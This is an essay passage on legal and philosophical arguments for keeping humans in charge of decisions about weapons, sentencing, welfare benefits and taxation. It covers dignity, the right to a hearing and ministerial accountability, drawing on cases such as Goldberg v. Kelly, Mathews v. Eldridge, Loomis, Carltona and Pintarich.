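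In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held, among other things, that shooting it down would violate the dignity of the people on board, even if it saved many more on the ground. Heyns treats this as a precedent against autonomous weapons, because the legislature had decided in advance, and in the abstract, that a certain category of people could be killed. He says the same of laws that make the death penalty mandatory for everyone who meets certain criteria. These are good examples of what dignity forbids, but humans were in charge in both. A minister would have given the order to fire, and judges pass the mandatory sentences. Heyns objects to fixing a person's fate by a general rule before anyone has looked at their case.

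A norm against treating people generically would exclude many machines and some human legislation, but not a machine that looked closely at each case. Heyns assumed that an autonomous weapon responds to its surroundings in a generic way, which was reasonable when he wrote. That assumption is much less safe for current AI systems, which can read a claimant's whole file and respond to its details. This part of the dignity argument therefore depends on what machines can do, although its supporters present it as a matter of principle.

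Human rights treaties also differ in how they treat dignity. Heyns notes that the European Convention on Human Rights does not list it as a right, and that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions it only in passing. But the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives every individual a right to respect for their dignity. The commission that interprets the Charter reads this right together with the right to life, as a right to a "dignified life". It has also said that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. If Acharya is right that norms take hold where local people can fit them to what they already believe, African governments may be more receptive to this graft than European ones.

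### Whether humans treat people any better

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2018), Amanda Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but points out that other weapons and technologies do too. An artillery crew that shells a map reference, for example, knows nothing about the people there. Sharkey concludes that campaigners should not rely on dignity alone, though she grants that it provokes a strong reaction.

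Supporters can reply that a human at least made a judgment before the shell was fired. Heyns asks for little more, since he wants human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack but does not insist on it for every release of force. His standard therefore can't be that someone considers each victim as an individual, because neither the artillery crew nor the officer who gave the order does that.

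Decisions by civil servants raise the same difficulty. Max Weber, the German sociologist, wrote that modern officials decide "without regard for persons", and thought this made bureaucracy fair and efficient. The Child Benefit families were also rows of data to HMRC's staff, and cases like this make Adam-Prassl's doubts about the right to a human decision plausible. The best reply is that an official can notice that something is wrong and make a phone call, but this is true only if the official has the time, information and authority to do so. A rule that respected dignity would have to guarantee those things as well as require a human decision-maker.

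Reducing a person to data isn't always an insult. An examiner who marks anonymous exam papers knows nothing about the candidates except their answers, and the candidates would have grounds for complaint if the examiner knew more. Whether someone has been treated as an object seems to depend on whether the decider used the right facts and took the person's interests into account.

The remaining claim is that machines can't understand what they decide. Heyns writes that machines lack morality and mortality, and by their nature can never grasp the importance of a life. Better accuracy would not refute this objection, so it is non-contingent in that sense, but it depends on a view about the nature of machines that some philosophers reject.

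If a machine understands nothing, it can't show a person respect, but it can't show contempt either, so it is hard to say who has done the wrong. The disrespect has to come from the people who put the machine in place. It is difficult to find contempt in a benefits office that adopts a system because it makes fewer mistakes, tests it properly and gives claimants an easy way to complain. The contempt is obvious if the office adopts a system it knows to be bad because the claimants are poor and unlikely to sue. On this reading, dignity is a standard for judging how an institution uses a machine, and doesn't rule out using one.

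Sparrow's distinction between the robot as killer and the robot as tool leads to much the same conclusion. Supporters assume what the argument was supposed to establish if they reply that handing a grave decision to something that understands nothing is always contemptuous, however good the motives.

### A fair machine and a prejudiced official

The assumption that humans do better looks weakest when the human is prejudiced. Heyns explains dignity partly through the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's phrase "equal concern and respect", and an official who refuses applicants because of their religion fails that standard. Applicants who care about their dignity have good reason to prefer a machine that gives religion no weight.

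One reply is that real machines often learn prejudice from the records people train them on. This objection is important in practice, but it doesn't apply to a machine that is fair. A better reply is that a fair machine should be compared with a fair official, and that a government that discovers a prejudiced official ought to replace him with a better one. This is a good answer if a department can find or train enough fair officials, but otherwise applicants have to live with the officials it has.

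In his conclusion, Heyns assumes that fully autonomous weapons clearly outperform soldiers and would save many lives. He would still forbid them, because he thinks human rights protect dignified life rather than bare survival. Human rights law, he points out, forbids torture even when it might save lives, and limits mass surveillance even when it might uncover terrorist plots.

The comparison with torture is only partly convincing. A torturer uses one person's suffering to benefit others, whereas the soldier killed by an autonomous weapon is, on these assumptions, someone the army could lawfully have killed anyway. The civilians whom better aim would have saved also have dignity, and nobody asked them whether they would accept a higher risk of death to keep the targeting human. Heyns, however, denies that the choice is between the lives of civilians and the dignity of combatants, because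 the machines will still make some errors, and civilians will suffer from them without anyone to hold responsible. That may well be right, but it is an argument from accountability. Lim seems right here that dignity alone cannot explain what is wrong with a better result.

Robots can also be programmed for restraint. Heyns himself describes a ground robot that approaches an unknown figure and returns fire only if shot at, which a frightened soldier might not dare to do. Such a cautious setting would spare some people whom soldiers would kill. This would not be mercy in Stigler's sense, because nobody would have chosen to spare those particular people. It is debatable how much that should matter to the people spared.

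### The papal texts

The head of the Catholic Church now makes the dignity argument. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) told a meeting of AI scientists and other experts at the Vatican on 30 October that certain decisions must never be delegated. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. The participants included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

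The address draws on *Magnifica Humanitas*, the pope's encyclical of May 2026. In a passage he quoted to the scientists, the encyclical denies that AI systems have experiences or bodies, go through joy and pain, or know from the inside what love, work, friendship and responsibility mean. The passage states the premise about understanding and gives fuller reasons for it than Heyns does. The Vatican's doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova* had already described human intelligence as embodied and relational in January 2025, and said that a machine can imitate it only in part.

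In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God made them in his image, and that dignity does not depend on their abilities. A norm grafted onto this belief should therefore survive any improvement in machines, at least among people who hold the belief. The pope is also following a precedent within his own Church, and he recalled that Pope Francis had told the G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The current pope encouraged the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

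Leo XIV also warned that a person whose name goes on a list or into a border control database may be reduced to a piece of data. The Italian text refers to a list of suspects, which suggests policing, while the English wording that Catholic Culture quotes has "target list", which suggests war. Both versions include the border database, so the argument applies to more than weapons.

He concludes from this that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". This rule is milder than the statement that certain decisions must never be delegated, because a government could let machines make many of these decisions under human supervision and still comply.

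Heyns makes a similar concession. He thinks humans could keep meaningful control even if they only wrote the original program and could override the machine afterwards, provided they had time to do so. He would probably also allow a robot to enter a building and kill a particular commander whom a human had identified. The commander can't appeal to the machine, just as he couldn't if it were fully autonomous. If a human's earlier choice is enough to respect his dignity, then the decisive wrong can't have been that he was reduced to data in his last moments. Supporters of the dignity argument have to choose between a demanding rule that would prohibit many weapons they are prepared to accept and a modest rule that the argument doesn't really explain.

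### From killing to loans and budgets

The pope's formula covers life, freedom and force, so it applies to criminal sentencing, detention and probably much of border control. It doesn't mention loans, jobs or benefits.

The dignity argument extends most easily to sentencing. Heyns observes that few people seriously propose computers as judges, and he thinks we would still see justice as a human affair even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a judge's. This is thin evidence, because it only shows what people found acceptable at the time. A better reason is that a judge who passes sentence condemns the offender on behalf of the community, and it is doubtful that a machine can condemn anybody. If being blamed by someone who understands blame is part of what an offender is owed, then no gain in accuracy would make up for a judge who can't do this. This reason doesn't apply to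 a bank that turns down a loan, because the bank isn't blaming the applicant for anything.

The dignity argument applies less clearly to welfare benefits. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2010 that human dignity, read together with the constitution's commitment to a social state, entitles everyone to the means for a minimally decent life. Stopping a poor family's money can therefore violate dignity fairly directly. But the family is entitled to the money, and a machine that paid it reliably would serve them better than an official who did not. Heyns notes that algorithms already influence credit, taxation and social benefits, and he treats this as a reason to ask how far the transfer of power should go, though he doesn't claim that each of these decisions violates dignity. A similar worry about people being reduced to their data influenced European data protection law.

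The same decision can be trivial for one person and ruinous for another. When a loan is refused, one applicant might have to go without a new kitchen while another might lose the family business. Advocates could say that the argument covers every "grave" decision, but then somebody would have to assess gravity in each case, and an office with a hundred thousand applications might well use a machine to do it.

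The argument as stated doesn't cover collective decisions. A budget doesn't single anyone out, so nobody can complain that the machine that drafted it reduced them in particular to an object. Government statisticians have always had to treat people as numbers to plan schools and hospitals.

Heyns offers a second version of the argument that does apply to them. He argues that autonomous weapons also damage the dignity of the people in whose name they kill, because dignity includes making moral choices and taking responsibility for the results. He worries less about any single attack than about societies losing control over war as a whole, after decades of relying on algorithms and with less reason to prevent wars themselves. The same argument could apply to citizens who leave their laws and budgets to AI systems. Leo XIV comes close to this view when he says the future of AI is not predetermined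 and that humans have a responsibility to guide it, change it and sometimes refuse it.

This version concerns the dignity of people who govern themselves, and it would apply even if the machine's budget were better for everyone. But it is closer to an argument for self-government than to the norm that became nearly universal in 1948, which protects individuals from what others do to them. Many governments that praise human dignity do not let their citizens govern themselves. The argument also leaves room for delegation. Parliaments already let central banks set interest rates without obviously giving up their voters' dignity, because they can take the power back. A parliament could reasonably defend delegating to an AI system if it could also take that power back and was still competent to use it.

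## The argument from the right to be heard

Unlike dignity, due process gives advocates a list of steps an office has to take before it stops somebody's money. A judge can check whether the office took them, and the person affected can insist on them without a theory of what machines understand. But an office can often keep the steps while replacing the people who carry them out.

### What a fair hearing contains

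The best-known version of the list comes from a dispute over welfare in New York City. Juan DeJesus, one of the people who sued, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction. He said he didn't use drugs, and he got his payments back the day after he filed his complaint. After the lawsuits began, the city introduced a procedure in which it would send recipients a letter with its reasons for stopping payments and give them seven days to ask a senior official for a review. They could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person.

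In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city had to hear people on welfare before it stopped paying them, because they had nothing else to live on. The city had to give them notice of its reasons and a chance to answer in person and question hostile witnesses. The decision-maker had to be impartial, with no part in the original decision, and had to state the reasons and evidence behind the result.

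The right to good administration, in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, includes much the same requirements. EU institutions must hear people before deciding, handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time, let them see their file, and give reasons. The American judges and the European drafters presumably assumed that officials would do all this, but neither list separately requires a human decision-maker.

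A machine can send a letter and wait a month as well as an official can, but giving the recipient a chance to answer is harder. The court wanted recipients to speak because many could not write well, and because a written statement doesn't let them adapt their argument to what the decider seems to find important. In 1970 only a person could hold such a conversation. An AI system can now ask a claimant what happened, follow up on the answer and explain which document would settle the matter. This is a hearing only if a good answer can change the result. An auditor could test for that by submitting invented cases in which the claimant is plainly right, which would be harder to do with a caseworker.

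The agency that runs a machine may have a stake in its decisions, even though the machine itself has no grudge against anyone. In 2013 Michigan introduced a system called MiDAS to handle unemployment claims. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* reports that the system labelled 40,195 claims fraudulent over about two years, and that roughly 85 per cent of those labels were wrong. Fraud carried heavy penalties, and the agency's revenues rose from $3 million to $69 million. *Goldberg* also bars officials from reviewing decisions they helped to make. A second copy of the same model would probably repeat the first one's mistakes, so an automated appeal would need a different system, though it is unclear how different that system would have to be.

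Machines can also produce reasons, but these may not be the real reasons for their decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish explanations that reveal how a system works from plausible approximations. Officials rationalise their decisions too. A lawyer can question an official under oath, but not a model. But a tester can run the model again with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an official.

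A machine could in principle supply most of what *Goldberg* requires, if the agency using it is honest. Some governments began automating simple cases decades ago. Norway was calculating housing benefits automatically by 1972 (Langford 2020, *Taming the Digital Leviathan*).

### What the Mathews test does to human review

The majority in *Goldberg* said that a hearing before benefits were terminated had "one function only", which was to protect recipients against mistakes. Six years later, the same court considered how much that protection was worth.

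A worker named Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and a back strain. In 1972 the authorities told him that his disability had ended. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, according to the opinion as FindLaw reproduces it, and when they stopped his benefits anyway he sued for a hearing. Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, ruled against him for the majority and set out three factors that determine how much procedure the government owes:

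1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of any additional safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguard would require.

Powell thought Eldridge needed a prior hearing less than the New York families did. Disability benefits don't depend on poverty, and decisions about them rest mostly on medical reports, which officials can assess on paper. He accepted that a wrong decision could leave a worker without benefits for more than a year. But he wrote that procedural rules should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

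To apply this test to human review, suppose a machine decides 10,000 benefit terminations and wrongly cuts off 500 families. The office pays officials $60 a case to review them all. The officials restore payments to 200 of the 500 families, but they also overrule the machine in 100 cases where it was right, so families who don't qualify keep their benefits. Review costs $600,000 and reduces the number of mistakes from 500 to 400, or $6,000 for each mistake averted. That is worth paying if a wrongful termination typically causes a family to lose its home, but not if it typically delays payments by a week.

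Now suppose the machine improves and wrongly cuts off only 100 families. The officials catch the same proportion of its errors as before and still wrongly overrule it 100 times.

| | Weaker machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Terminations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Machine's errors | 500 | 100 |
| Errors that review corrects | 200 | 40 |
| Correct decisions that review spoils | 100 | 100 |
| Errors after review | 400 | 160 |
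| Cost of review | $600,000 | $600,000 |

Review now costs the office $600,000 and adds 60 mistakes. These reviewers correct 40 per cent of the machine's errors but spoil 100 correct decisions, so review reduces mistakes only when the machine makes more than 250 errors. A lawyer who demanded human review of the weaker machine on grounds of accuracy would have to oppose review of the better one on the same grounds.

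Advocates can reply that the two kinds of mistake aren't equally bad. Even with the better machine, review puts 40 families back on benefits. If wrongly cutting off a family is more than two and a half times as bad as wrongly paying someone, review still does more good than harm, leaving its cost aside. Powell's first factor, what the recipient stands to lose, arguably supports giving wrongful terminations more weight. But if the machine improves again, to ten errors, of which officials catch four, a wrongful termination would have to be more than 25 times as bad as a wrongful payment for review to do more good than harm, and each family restored would cost $150,000.

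Courts don't make calculations like these, at least not openly. Powell wrote that cost alone was not decisive. He also distrusted bare statistics, with some reason, because estimates of how often officials reversed disability decisions ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent depending on the method of counting.

The example also assumes that reviewers work from the same file as the machine. The Child Benefit families knew they had come home, but HMRC's data didn't show it. A hearing that brings out such facts can improve even a very good system, but the improvement comes from asking the family, which a machine can also do.

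### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq examines the reasons people give for such a right and finds none of them sufficient. He discusses decisions that governments make in large numbers and have plenty of past data on, such as those about welfare and bail.

He begins with accuracy. American courts promise a system that keeps the overall risk of error acceptably low, not a correct decision in every case. Huq thinks machines generally make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do, and that adding a person afterwards often leads to more mistakes. He cites two studies in which probation officers who overrode risk assessments made the predictions less accurate overall. He also points to federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court freed them in 2005 from binding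 guidelines, which Huq regards as a very simple algorithm. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. The sentencing evidence is weaker than the probation studies because there is no agreed set of correct sentences to compare with the actual ones.

Michigan's experience suggests that people can help when the machine is bad. According to Psyche, officials working with MiDAS made false findings of fraud about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the system alone. The two groups of claims may have differed, but the gap is large. Huq replies that 44 per cent is hardly better than tossing a coin, and that the state needed a better system altogether. The state did need one, but claimants who were spared a false accusation because an official looked at their file would probably not have wanted to wait for it.

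People might also value taking part for its own sake. Huq doubts that the law protects this interest, since most criminal defendants take part through a lawyer, and even those who represent themselves must follow rules they may not understand. He adds that some people would find a machine less humiliating than an official. He also suspects that the wish to deal with a human is partly a habit that our children may not share.

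Huq takes more seriously the argument that people need to supply facts and reasons. He borrows an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake, and she got the error corrected only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that if there were a right of appeal, some applicants whom the machine had rightly refused would use it too, and a reviewer can't easily tell the honest applicants from the rest. Wealthier and better-educated people would probably appeal more often. Where the law lists the relevant facts in advance, new reasons might not matter. If the machine's data omit an important fact, Huq thinks the government should add it for everyone.

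This last suggestion works only for facts that recur. A government can add a field for people who return from Dublin by land, but it cannot list every odd thing that might happen to a family. Huq was also writing about systems that score a fixed set of variables. Current AI systems can read a letter about something their designers never thought of, which weakens both his argument that new reasons are often irrelevant and the claim that only a human could consider them.

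Another objection is that machines judge people by what is true of a group. Huq answers with the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, while away, can guess that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees it has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen another colour if the screen had not been blue. Huq thinks the state may predict from group data but has more reason to want the friend's kind of evidence when it blames someone for a past act. Otherwise people would face punishment whatever they had done, and punishment would not deter them. He plays this point down because most government systems make predictions, but Michigan's fraud findings were accusations about the past that carried penalties. The distinction is a good reason to require individual evidence, but a machine can use such evidence, and an official may ignore it.

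Huq also considers effects on society as a whole. Requiring human involvement slows the state down, which might be useful if it restrains the use of armed drones. Machines may also give governments and large companies even more power over individuals. Huq shares some of these worries but doubts that individuals can correct the imbalance by appealing their own cases.

Huq proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. In the Psyche essay he adds that a mandatory audit or an ombudsman should enforce the right, since the people who complain aren't a fair sample of those the machine has wronged. Such enforcement would probably have caught MiDAS's errors early. But industry standards may be low, and a system can pass its audit and still be wrong about Catherine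 Taylor. Huq accepts this, just as criminal courts accept some wrongful convictions. Convicted people can at least appeal, though, and it is hard to see why a benefits claimant should have to settle for a system that is right on average.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, largely agrees with Huq. Writing in The Regulatory Review, he argues that due process has always been flexible about how much explanation a decision needs, and that machines should be compared with the officials we actually have, some of whom keep people waiting for years. He notes that eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and customers who have used the system are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. He expects people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision. The eBay example only partly helps his case, because a dissatisfied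 customer can shop elsewhere, while a benefits claimant has only one government to deal with.

### What accuracy leaves out

Huq is persuasive if the purpose of a hearing is to get the facts right. His critics have to show that a hearing serves some other purpose, and that serving it requires a human.

A hearing may matter because it recognises the person. The legal philosopher T. R. S. Allan connects the law's claim on citizens' allegiance to their participation as morally responsible equals. Huq admits in a footnote that he may not have a complete answer to this. He doesn't think a state must involve each person in its decisions to be legitimate, but he offers no theory of legitimacy of his own. Metikoš and van Domselaar likewise distinguish the value of contesting a decision to correct errors from its value as a form of respect. They lean towards a theory that treats litigants as people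 in relationships with others.

On this view, the state owes a mother a hearing before it stops her benefits, even if she plainly no longer qualifies. A machine can record what she says, but it is doubtful that a machine can acknowledge her. She needs a person to listen, and that person needs the authority to act on what she says, because otherwise the hearing is for show. This reason for human authority is non-contingent, but American courts have not built the law of benefits on it, which is its weakness as a graft. *Goldberg* gave the prior hearing a single function, and none of Powell's three factors is recognition. Advocates who rely on this reason attach their norm to a philosophical theory of hearings, which has far less precedent behind it than the rule judges enforce. The theory also depends on the same disputed premise about understanding as the argument from dignity.

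A human can also depart from a rule when applying it would be cruel or absurd. Huq replies, correctly, that nobody has a right to mercy. But a prisoner with no right to a pardon can still ask for one, and asking is pointless unless somebody can grant it. The better objection is that discretion also lets in prejudice, as the sentencing studies suggest. A government could also give an AI system the power to make exceptions, and the system might use it more evenly than officials do. The argument would then shift from hearings to who may set aside a law that a parliament has passed and whether anyone would answer for doing so.

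People sometimes want to contest the rule itself. Altagracia Guzman, another plaintiff in *Goldberg*, feared losing her benefits because she had not helped the city sue her estranged husband. She argued that the policy did not apply to the facts of her case. A machine that applied the policy exactly as the city understood it would have rejected her argument and been accurate by the city's standard. The plaintiffs together went further and overturned the procedure for everyone.

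Huq concedes that human decisions help keep the law open to revision, but he thinks a political system can provide for revision elsewhere. He seems right that revision doesn't require a human in each of 10,000 cases, though it does require that a case can reach people with authority over the rule, and that claimants know enough about the decision to contest it. This supports a right to contest a machine's decision before humans, which is the weakest of the three versions of the human-authority norm. But unlike a norm based on accuracy, it would still hold as AI improves, because applying a bad rule more reliably does more harm.

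### What courts have required

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the case people cite most often for a right to a human judge. The sentencing judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its developer kept the method secret. Loomis argued that the score deprived him of a sentence based on accurate information and his own circumstances, and that the software wrongly took his sex into account.

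The defendant lost, and no justice dissented. The court held that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine the sentence. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the judge had explained that other, independent factors supported his use of the score. He had used it to "corroborate" a sentence he would have imposed anyway, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the court also warned that the software's risk factors might correlate with race and that Wisconsin had not calibrated the software for its own population.

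Huq reads the ruling as barring full automation, and it does protect the judge's role, but it does much less for the defendant. A judge who has seen a high score can usually find other reasons for a long sentence, and may sincerely believe that those reasons were decisive. Loomis still could not find out how the software had weighed the facts about him.

Teachers in Houston had more success by challenging the secrecy of their ratings. Their school district rated them partly on a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. A private company calculated the scores, and neither the teachers nor the district could check them (Education Week, 2017). The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. In May 2017 a federal judge let the due process claim go ahead because teachers had too little information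 to challenge a dismissal. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, quotes the finding that the system posed "a realistic threat" to their constitutionally protected interest in their jobs.

The district settled that October, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* reports, so the judge never gave a final ruling on the claim. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement would in practice end dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the judge's standards. The district already had human managers to dismiss people, and this did not satisfy the judge. The case therefore gives advocates of human authority only limited support, since the due process claim would have been much weaker if the company had disclosed its method, with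 or without more human involvement.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) also emphasises evidence. It collects 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, challengers who got at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 out of 109, while those who got none succeeded in one out of 11. The difference is probably weak evidence that access caused the wins, as Stewart acknowledges, because strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. Stewart also coded all the cases alone. Stewart proposes a right to change the inputs and see whether the decision changes. Loomis could have learned a good deal this way without the company having to expose its code, and the right wouldn't require a human decider.

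European law has moved in a similar direction. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of automated decisions, and said its main purpose is to help people contest them. This right comes from the GDPR and covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that it would therefore apply to a robot judge but not to the tools that courts are adopting, such as one in a Dutch pilot that helps judges write criminal verdicts. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends a right to an explanation to some systems that only assist a human decision-maker.

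The law is less settled on whether a machine may act as a court. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a reasoned judgment and a chance to respond to the other side's case. Metikoš and van Domselaar, writing in December 2025, found no case law on what the article means for AI in the courtroom. In the United States, Huq thinks the Sixth Amendment's right to a jury would probably prevent a machine from deciding whether a defendant is guilty. That is the clearest requirement of a human decider in this body of law, and it would hold however accurate the machine became. But it comes from the right to a jury, not the right to be heard, so it doesn't help a benefits claimant, who never had a jury.

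### Decisions that carry no right to a hearing

People have a right to be heard when a decision singles them out. Two Denver cases show where American courts draw the line. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that landowners had a right to argue their case when the city charged them for paving their street. In 1915 it held that nobody had such a right when the state raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent. The increase also cost people money, but it affected everyone and the state could not hear them all, so the remedy for a bad general rule was political.

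Budgets, legislation and most policy therefore fall outside this norm. If an AI system drafted a city's budget and closed a library, the library's users would have no more right to a hearing than they have now. Governments often consult the public about these decisions, and some laws require them to, but consultation doesn't entitle anyone to a decision on their own case.

The right to be heard also doesn't cover most uses of force, since an army can't give its targets notice. Nor does it cover many decisions that come before the one a person can contest. A tax office doesn't have to hear people before it decides whom to investigate, even though an investigation can be an ordeal. The constitutional rules mostly don't bind private companies either. A bank that refuses a loan may owe the applicant an explanation under consumer law, but the US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds governments,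 and Article 41 binds the EU's own institutions.

The gap matters most in the design of the systems. Somebody has to decide how sure a system must be before it stops a payment. In the invented example, a stricter setting might have spared hundreds of families, and no reviewer checking one file at a time would have noticed the problem. A family could ask for a hearing about its own benefits but could not demand one about the setting.

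## The argument from accountability and ministerial responsibility

A committee of MPs can call a Treasury minister or the head of HMRC and ask how sure a system has to be before it stops a payment, who chose that threshold, and how they expected it to affect families. No claimant has to bring a case first, so accountability covers much of what the right to be heard leaves out. But British ministers have always answered for thousands of decisions they did not make, so it isn't obvious why accountability requires a human to make them.

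### Which parts a machine cannot fill

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that the consequences can be good as well as bad. In the Child Benefit affair, HMRC was the actor and Parliament's committees were the forum.

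Suppose an AI system had run the exercise and the MPs questioned it. It could list every case it had closed, describe the data it used and answer follow-up questions for as long as they liked, though its stated reasons might not be its real ones. But it would have no duty to explain anything. Officials who refuse to answer a committee can get into trouble, whereas a system answers because its operator set it up to, and the operator could change that.

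Imposing consequences on the system is harder still. HMRC could retrain it or switch it off, and that might well fix the fault. But the loss would fall on HMRC, because the system has no salary, seat or career to lose and, as far as anyone knows, does not mind being switched off.

A machine could help the forum by reading all 23,794 case files and finding the pattern officials missed, but it could not replace Parliament, which has the right to judge ministers because voters elected its members. The argument against replacement is weaker for other forums, such as auditors, whose authority rests mostly on expertise and independence.

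So a machine can't be the actor who answers. This doesn't show that a machine can't decide, because Bovens's definition doesn't require the actor who answers for a decision to have made it. The actor can even be an organisation.

### The official as the minister's other self

British law has long allowed officials to make decisions for which a minister answers. During the Second World War an assistant secretary in a ministry requisitioned a factory owned by a company called Carltona. The company objected that the minister had not considered the matter himself. It lost in the Court of Appeal in 1943, and the case gave its name to the Carltona principle. FTB's *Government Powers* (2020), a set of barristers' seminar slides, quotes a later statement of the principle, that an official's decision on the minister's behalf is "constitutionally the decision of the minister himself". The law treats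 the official as the minister's alter ego, so the minister has not delegated anything.

The main reason for the principle is practical. AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making* explains that ministers cannot personally exercise every function that legislation gives them. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment in *Carltona*, also relied on the minister's accountability to Parliament, where a minister who left an important matter to someone too junior would have to answer for that choice.

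Both reasons apply fairly well to a computer. A minister with 24,000 cases needs help, and one who gave them to a bad system could answer to Parliament for choosing it. But the principle has only ever applied to officials. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* describes an implied power to authorise "an official". Officials owe duties of their own, and can refuse an unlawful instruction or warn the minister about it. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, argues that the principle cannot cope with decisions that algorithms make, or help to make, in a minister's name. The British Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) has raised a wider doubt about how well the methods of judicial review suit decisions by AI. A court would be taking a large step if it called software the minister's other self without a statute to support it.

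Ministers must take some decisions themselves and may not leave them even to officials. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because a junior minister had made the order to detain him and the Secretary of State had not considered it personally. Daly's *Escape from Carltona?* recounts that the court concluded Parliament had meant "such a crucial decision" for the Secretary of State alone. Daly also cites a Professor Joseph, who holds that ministers must personally carry out legislative functions and make important decisions affecting individuals.

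This is about as close as the law on ministers comes to the full human-authority norm. Nobody suggested that the junior minister was more likely to make a mistake, so a more accurate substitute would not have met the objection. But a personal decision can require fairly little of ministers, who do not have to read every relevant document and may rely on what their departments tell them. A minister who read a two-page summary by an AI system and signed it would probably still count as having decided personally.

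### Whether a decision needs a mind

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, spoke to both men, entered some details into a template for bulk letters, and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office cancelled only a very small part of the interest and held him liable for the rest.

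In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, offered to settle the whole debt, but two of them ruled against the taxpayer, Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel the interest needed both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expressed it. Celantano, the tax officer, had never reached a conclusion about the interest because he wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

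Justice Duncan Kerr, dissenting, expected it to happen more often. He wrote that Australian departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown what it had put in writing by saying its officer had been thinking something else. Pintarich then tried and failed to take the case to the High Court, according to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, which warns that the tax office could now use the same argument about other automated letters.

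The ruling treats a conclusion in somebody's mind as part of what a decision is, which seems to support human authority over AI, but it helped the tax collector. A citizen may be unable to rely on a favourable letter from a machine, and may find that an unfavourable one is not a "decision" they can challenge. *Deliberation and automation* argues for a flexible, modern reading of the word in Australia's judicial review statute for reasons like these. The ruling is also limited in scope, because it concerned an officer who misused a template, and the majority accepted that their general account of a decision might not suit every legal question.

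Parliaments can avoid the problem by statute. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* records that since 2001 an Australian law has let the head of the social security department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Similar provisions now operate across the government. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) describes the usual wording, under which the law takes the system's decision "to be made by the nominated person". That person is normally the minister or someone senior in the agency. If the agency is a separate legal entity, the nominated person can be the agency itself, and no human need be named.

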